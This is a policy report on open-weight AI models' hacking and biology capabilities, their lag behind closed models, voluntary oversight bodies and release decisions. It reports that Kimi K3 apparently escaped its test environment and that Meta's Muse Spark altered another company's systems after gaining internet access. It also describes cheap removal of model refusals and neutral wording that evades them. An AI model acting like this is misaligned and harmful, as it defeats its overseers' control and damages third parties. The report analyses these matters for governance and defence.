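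If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need roughly 300 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A successful Kimi run cost about $42, so 300 Kimi runs would cost under $13,000 if failed runs cost about the same. But knowing which model is slightly better would hardly change what defenders should do. They mainly need to know whether a downloadable model can complete the attack at all, and ten attempts were enough to show that one can.

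The $42 figure leaves out failed attempts. If every attempt costs $42 and three in ten succeed, an attacker pays about $140 per success, which is still far less than the cost of hiring a skilled person.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model failed all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, and that AISI concluded neither can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. But 12 attempts are too few to rule out occasional success, because a model with a one in ten chance of succeeding on each attempt would fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. The results do show that both models are far behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, which succeeded in every run they completed.

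### Why estimates of the lag differ

CAISI measures the lag by combining many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. In its version, borrowed from educational testing, the probability that a model solves a single task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American models had the same capability.

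In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with this method, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and the leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 1260. A 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at about eight months.

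CAISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, uses a third method, an index of hacking ability, and estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

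| Open-weight model | Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | About 4 months |
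| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Faisal, on AISI's tests | Three new ranges | About 4.5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of subjects. CAISI's own two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by about two months. Long tasks also tend to give a longer lag than short ones, as in AISI's results for both models.

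Results also depend on who chooses the benchmarks. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own set of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a well-known public science test they were almost level, at 90% and 91%. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference between them.

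CAISI's trend lines compare American developers with Chinese ones. This is nearly the same as comparing closed models with open ones as long as the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the two comparisons would diverge if a leading Chinese company stopped publishing its weights.

The lag also depends on which dates are used. The figure of four and a half months for Kimi K3.1 Pro runs from the release of Mythos 5 to the release of Kimi, but nobody could download Kimi until November. The lag is longer if it is counted to the publication of the weights, and longer still if it is counted from when Anthropic finished training Mythos 5.

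Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, gives the same range for the general gap between open and closed models. The lower end seems safer for planning, because a defender loses less by preparing too early than too late. None of the estimates can be used to predict how long the next capability will take to spread. For example, the lag for completing Zero Energy will be known only once an open-weight model completes it.

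The danger from open-weight models can grow even when their lag behind closed models is steady. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, but closed models made some of their largest advances in hacking in the spring of 2026, and open models have now reproduced much of that progress. The capabilities that now reach open models after a five-month delay are much greater than those that reached them a year ago.

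### Biology

There is no comparable public estimate of the lag for dangerous biology, although AISI tests biology and chemistry extensively. It has written more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject. It also asks models to write laboratory instructions, which it grades on a ten-point scale and has partly checked in a real laboratory. In one of its experiments, non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible plan than those who used only the internet.

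These results mainly describe the best models available up to October 2025. AISI's report combines them into trends and does not give the number of months it took an open-weight model to reach each level afterward. AISI also withholds details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but makes the results harder for outsiders to check or repeat.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could therefore look more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate hint.

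General science tests suggest a fairly small gap. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. But someone can do well on such questions without being able to get an experiment to work. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models is more directly relevant, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and the comparison is now more than a year old. A voluntary body therefore knows much less about how much time it has in biology.

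### Testing without permission

An institute needs little help from the developer to test an open-weight model. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two scores published by the developer, Z.ai. Anyone with the money and expertise can do the same. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of problems.

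The institutes needed the developers' cooperation to measure the full capabilities of the closed American models, because only the developer can provide a version with the outer safeguards switched off. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating, the institutes could still test every open-weight model, but they would know less about how far behind the open models were and what was coming next.

The institutes haven't run every test that published weights allow. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's safeguard results suggest. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks whose wording didn't sound malicious. An attacker could avoid many refusals by wording requests neutrally, and could train away the rest. The hostile fine-tuning that AISI recommends to others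 would give a better estimate of the worst case but take more resources.

Testing before the weights are released is more limited. When the institutes assessed Kimi K3, it was available only through a hosted service, and they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how it was hosted. An institute can ask for more time or better access before release, but the developer does not have to agree.

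### Using the period of notice

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. Their advance warning comes from tests of closed models. By the time AISI reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro, people could already download it, so the preparation time for that level of capability was over.

The warning is often too short. The hospitals in the earlier example needed eighteen months to replace vulnerable software, so a warning of four to seven months would leave them exposed for eleven to fourteen. Competing developers can also shorten defenders' head start, even before open-weight models catch up. Axios pointed out that defenders were supposed to get a head start when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching its results within a month.

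Some useful measures take much less than four months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to get the basics right and to use AI in their own defence. The results on the new ranges suggest that basic protection is needed but isn't enough, since Kimi K3.1 Pro got past antivirus software on Doing Life. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* recommends treating basic protection as a minimum. A network more like Zero Energy, with no known weaknesses, appears to be a much harder target for today's open models.

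The Japanese institute proposes that security teams use the test results to help decide which flaws to repair first. Teams usually have more flaws than they have time to repair, and they set the order using severity scores and lists of flaws that criminals already exploit. They would also consider which flaws an open-weight model can now exploit. When a model succeeds at a new task, a team would check which weakness the model's code actually used, whether the organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether the repair is already in place. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair just because no model has yet exploited the flaw in a test.

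Britain's cyber security centre expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model able to complete Zero Energy would arrive between April and July, counting from AISI's December report on the GPT-6 Astra models.

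## Surveys and audits of membership, promises and use

Moonshot AI and Z.ai made the open-weight models that did best in the institutes' hacking tests, and neither company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Signatory lists, scorecards of companies' promises and download figures give some idea of how much of the open-weight world the voluntary bodies reach.

### Members and signatories

The Frontier Model Forum's only members are the six companies on its board. Its news archive lists no additions since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Some members have released open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. But most of the leading open-weight developers of 2026 are not members, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

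According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

Most of the outsiders would fail on the published guidelines alone. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, also faces a political obstacle. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, so even American companies willing to share technical details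 with it would have to be careful.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is mostly useful for closed models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists examples of what members share, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights without breaking in and train the safeguards away without a jailbreak. Members' warnings about dangerous capabilities are more relevant, because what a closed model can do now is a fair guide to what open-weight models will be able to do some months later.

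The Frontier Model Forum also manages a research fund that paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. The Forum reports that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test. A safety institute could therefore run it on an open-weight model whose developer has never dealt with the Forum.

Governments have collected signatures from a wider group of companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign. The signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. If the Future of Life Institute is right, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published theirs by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.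 Z.ai did help Concordia AI write a framework for open-weight developers in general, but it is a non-binding proposal and does not commit Z.ai to anything about its own releases.

Chinese companies have also made promises at home. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China published a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute dismissed such companies' pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". They may still be of some use, because a Western safety body that wants to reach DeepSeek or Alibaba can approach the alliance as an obvious counterpart.

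### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of AI companies' promises. It covers eight commitments that sixteen companies, none of them Chinese, made in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others in discussion with their colleagues.

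The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The Forum only admits companies that already publish safety guidelines and review their models, which is much of what the audit rewards, so its members' higher scores aren't necessarily due to the Forum. Membership also directly earned most of its members a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that indicator is one of 30 and accounts for only about three of the 33 or 34 percentage points between the two groups. The audit can't show how much of the rest comes from the Forum's influence and how much from its choice of members.

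A company could also score badly by disclosing little. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting their model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) Weak security would be alarming, because theft is one way for a closed model to become public, but these scores don't measure security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and some of those with a zero may be well protected.

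Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, although eight of them make no models that produce either. Even an accurate score would not show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to answer this question.

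The commitments also fit open-weight models badly. The first version, from July 2023, covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The companies that joined in September signed a version covering models more powerful than their own best. An open-weight model that catches up with the leading closed models after six months would fall outside the July version, although it may be easier to misuse than those models were.

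### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard covers more of the important open-weight developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They considered evidence up to 3 June. The overall score averages the grades for the six areas, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0.

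| Company | Forum member | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | Yes (Google) | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 |
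| Mistral | No | Yes | No | 0.33 |

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, outside tests before release and rewards for reporting flaws. This is more worrying for open-weight developers than for closed ones, because open-weight developers can't withdraw a released model if later tests find problems. The reviewers did find Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the four to answer the Institute's survey.

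The index has no grade for Moonshot AI because the Institute chose companies partly from a ranking of models in April 2026, three months before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. That model matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests.

Some of the indicators are open to objection. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the Institute about policy. A third is whether a company protects its models against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which no open-weight developer knows how to do. The experts could also weight the indicators however they liked. These choices might change the order of companies with similar scores, such as Z.ai and Alibaba, but they are unlikely to explain why Anthropic scored more than five times as high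 as DeepSeek.

A more serious problem is that the index mostly grades what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' reports are true. Chinese developers may look worse than they are, since they answer mainly to regulators and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies. The Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this bias. It also thinks the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba reflect those rules more than the companies' own initiative.

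### Weaker promises to pause

The companies at the top of the index have weakened some of their strongest promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. It now promises to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had reserved the option to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

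The main justification is that if a careful company stops and its rivals continue, it loses its lead and the public may be no safer. But a company's promise then depends on how its rivals behave, and those rivals now include open-weight developers that have published no safety framework. Developers outside the Forum therefore weaken its members' promises, as the theory of competitor-based risk assessment would predict.

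Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported being able to slow or halt work on the most advanced models. They want this to happen only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at once on identical terms that others can verify, and no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute adds that the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

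A voluntary body could draft these definitions without compelling anyone, and an agreed text might save months if companies ever wanted to use it. But verifying that a Chinese competitor had stopped training would almost certainly require governments.

### Model cards and use policies

Company-wide scorecards reveal little about the model files people download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a document that describes the model for its users, and 75% included some safety information. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

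The 75% figure probably overstates how well the cards document safety. Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related keywords and found that many cards gave only general warnings, such as that a model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. They also rarely disclosed whether the developer had trained the model on another model's outputs, which makes the source of its behaviour hard to trace.

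A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its card covered these subjects. The developer's habits mattered much more. This is fairly good news for a voluntary body, which would need to persuade a few large developers instead of thousands of small ones. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, made up 19% of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the model cards don't mention it. Adding it would raise the share of models whose cards mention a policy from 21% to 40%.

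The extra policies might not bind anyone, however. About 61% of the 500 models, including Alibaba's, have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences conflict with a separate list of forbidden uses and often override it. Even with a suitable licence, a developer usually can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. A use policy won't do much to stop criminals, though it can guide companies that want to behave responsibly.

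Safeguards are rarer among specialised biology models. Epoch AI found them in about 3% of 375 such models, or roughly eleven. Many of the others are probably harmless, so this doesn't mean that 97% of dangerous biology models are unprotected. But the few safeguards that exist may not last, since Maiwald and colleagues reversed data filtering in protein models for less than $80.

### Use that nobody counts

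*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, August 2026) reported that companies were starting to look beyond American developers for their AI. This shift is hard to measure because an open-weight model has no central operator who could count its users.

One of the few public sources of data on model use is OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025 and now handle the majority, according to a Mozilla report. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* summarises the report and adds that the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all have published weights.

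OpenRouter's figures could overstate or understate open models' share of all AI use. They exclude the many large customers who buy access to closed models directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company, as well as people who run open-weight models on their own machines. The figures are still good evidence that developers who can easily switch between models often choose open ones.

Downloads are no better as a measure. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported jointly on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But very small models, those with under a billion weights, account for 83% of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face,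 and no model released in 2026 had reached its top 25 by August, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's own analysis. Few of those downloads can involve models with worrying abilities in hacking or biology.

A single download can also lead to heavy use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Its use may therefore appear in public data as a few downloads, with no OpenRouter traffic and no income for Alibaba.

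Spending by users is an equally poor guide. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. At that minimum, the total would have been $125,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, although one in a larger system might take six months.

Customers sometimes don't know which model a product uses. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The committees recommend that companies list the models inside their products. A voluntary body could ask its members for such lists now, but they wouldn't cover companies that didn't join.

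The committees' chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese technology and presented the three companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is. The facts about each company are more reliable, since they come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings. The cases concern ordinary business use and don't measure misuse. Ordinary use is a problem for a safety body only if the model behaves badly or makes the company dependent on a supplier it can't trust.

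### Official reports of attacks

Official evidence that attackers use open models became much stronger in the autumn of 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This doesn't establish that the attacker downloaded the weights, because DeepSeek also offers its models through a hosted service, where it could close the attacker's account.

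In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a program send requests to a hosted model.) The most prominent of these testing tools was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

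The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel. It said that they exploited known weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions might be stealthier. They made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An automated tool can search a whole network continuously, and it may find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that people had overlooked for years.

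This suggests that the marginal risk comes less from new kinds of attack than from attackers being able to target more organisations. An organisation with poor security might once have escaped attack because nobody looked for its weaknesses. Martin reports that the NCSC's technical experts also expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

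We can't tell from the warning how much of this is due to open weights. The NCSC mentions both open models and illegal resellers, who may be selling access to closed models, but doesn't estimate how much either contributes. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably buy more stolen access instead. They would then depend on a service whose operator might detect them, which would put them at a disadvantage but probably wouldn't stop them all.

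Attackers who use open models have little trouble getting past their safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees estimated it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is much more than retraining a small model costs, but a criminal group that expects to rob a bank could easily afford it.

In December the NCSC published a more urgent warning about the most advanced models. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says their progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC's November message was reassuring in that the attacks used only familiar weaknesses, but this describes what attackers could do with the models they had that autumn.

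## Case reports of release decisions, 2019 to 2026

Attackers can use an open-weight model only if someone has published or leaked it. Some of these releases are well documented, and it helps to compare them by asking who could have stopped the release, whom the developer consulted, what happened, and what anyone could undo afterwards.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a much smaller version first and larger ones over the following months. Several university research groups it consulted studied how believable readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but only OpenAI could have stopped the release. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no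 strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing time, so the nine-month staged release delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

Meta tried a simple form of tiered release in February 2023, when it gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could have prevented the leak by keeping the weights on its own machines, but it could not undo it. People kept sharing copies after Meta asked hosts to take them down. By mid-March, a programmer had run the smallest version on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for under $600.

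DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. DeepSeek or the Chinese government could have stopped the release, and no safety institute reported testing the model beforehand. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app within days, but this did not affect the weights. The American company Perplexity soon retrained R1 to discuss subjects that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid.

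R1 also changed what other developers did. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but one of its product directors said R1 changed the leadership's thinking by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its hosted service. He added that American customers would not trust a closed Chinese service anyway (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). One open release can make the next more likely, which is another way in which developers' decisions are not independent, although the simple version of the unilateralist's curse assumes they are.

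### Two closed models and an open one

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. Two weeks later Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service and promised to publish the weights before the end of July.

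| | Anthropic's two models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Anthropic or the US government | Moonshot AI or the Chinese government |
| Outside involvement | A government order, after launch | Tests by AISI and CAISI, after launch but before the weights came out |
| What happened | Anthropic withdrew the models for 19 days | Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment |
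| What anyone could undo | The launch and the withdrawal | The hosted service, but not the downloads |

Both American decisions were reversible because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Customers lost access for less than three weeks, even if the withdrawal was a mistake. Publishing Kimi K3's weights could not be undone if it proved to be a mistake.

The contrast is less damning for the voluntary bodies than it may look. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, so the two institutes did not allow a greater danger than the one the US government stopped. The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI reported measurements and did not ask for a delay, so Moonshot AI did not ignore a warning to wait. But the assessment came out only four days before the weights. If the results had been alarming, the institutes would have had very little time to persuade a company that had already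 announced its plans.

Only the Chinese government could have ordered a delay, and some Americans had expected it to. Cheung and Wang cite Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI. The day after Kimi K3's launch, he wrote that he was surprised China still allowed the open release of such a capable model. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took less than a day to replace Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard.

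### The American review framework

Meanwhile, the US government was working on a less drastic way to examine new models than export controls. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official confirmed only that it was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting on 4 August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

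Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described that meeting to journalists. The framework tests models' hacking abilities. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reports that it asks a developer to submit a model before release only if the model is American, closed and among the best at hacking on performance benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were most likely to have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Ramkumar's sources thought developers and the White House could disagree about which models counted as state of the art.

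Participation is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came up later. OpenAI had already delayed the release of its latest models while the administration finished the framework. The review therefore delayed a release despite having no stated legal force, but the models were closed, and the government had recently shown that it could take other measures.

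*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting framework, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to POLITICO. Their account suggests that the exemption covers all open-weight models, whereas the Journal and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describe an exemption for those made by US companies. The difference probably matters little, because if the framework covers only closed American models, as the Journal reported, a Chinese open-weight model like Kimi K3 falls outside it without needing an exemption.

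According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the exemption seems to have resulted partly from a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed a separate suggestion by some officials to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare recounts that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions.

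Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights encourage competition, lower costs, and let customers keep control of their data without depending on a single supplier. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which gave American engineers a shared foundation to build on. The letter also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control them after release.

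These are good reasons not to ban open models, but they do not justify skipping a voluntary test of a highly capable one. Testing could burden small developers, but few of them make models that are among the world's best at hacking. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and publishes its own models. Perhaps more important for voluntary oversight, Microsoft and Meta both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its members would find it hard to agree on a campaign against open releases, even if some wanted one.

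MacCarthy objects to the exemption with an example from Meta. During a hacking test in 2026, a mistake by the testing company Irregular gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense for that version to need less testing because Meta intends to give it away. He adds that open models can misbehave in tests too, citing researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

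A review of an open model could measure what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give defenders a few weeks' notice. This answers a common defence of the exemption, that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy himself describes a researcher who asked an open-weight Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer, though it may not have worked. He replies to the defence that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. His reply is weaker because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and close the account.

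Removing the exemption would not by itself cover many more models. A test that applies only to the leading models, like the one in the White House commitments of July 2023, leaves out those that catch up some months later. A framework meant to cover dangerous open releases would need to apply to every model above a fixed level of ability.

The framework's text is still secret. It had not appeared by 10 September, when CBS News reported on growing concern about AI threats. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing in early November. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for publication. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while most open-source developers were left out of the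 preview. Secrecy also removes one of the main uses of a voluntary standard, because a developer in Paris or Beijing who might choose to copy a good American test cannot do so without reading it.

### Why Beijing allows open releases

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government has still shown concern for safety. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source but also asked for stronger measures against loss of control. Webster sees a tension between the two aims that China has not yet resolved.

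Open releases have been very useful to China. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff, and challenge American companies' prices. They also help developers cope with China's shortage of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve millions of users while training the next model. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can supply the machines to run the model. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

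Cheung and Wang add that open weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to run a published model well. The state also values open weights for its security, because government offices, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier, foreign or domestic, can cut them off.

Webster doubts the popular theory that Beijing will eventually fear dissidents armed with open models. Reaching large numbers of people in China means passing several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An engineer at Z.ai made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang about foreign threats, saying that few people have the computing power to use such a model at a scale that would endanger China, and that the one country that does, the United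 States, already has stronger models. That argument was more convincing in July, before Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a defended network for about $42 a run.

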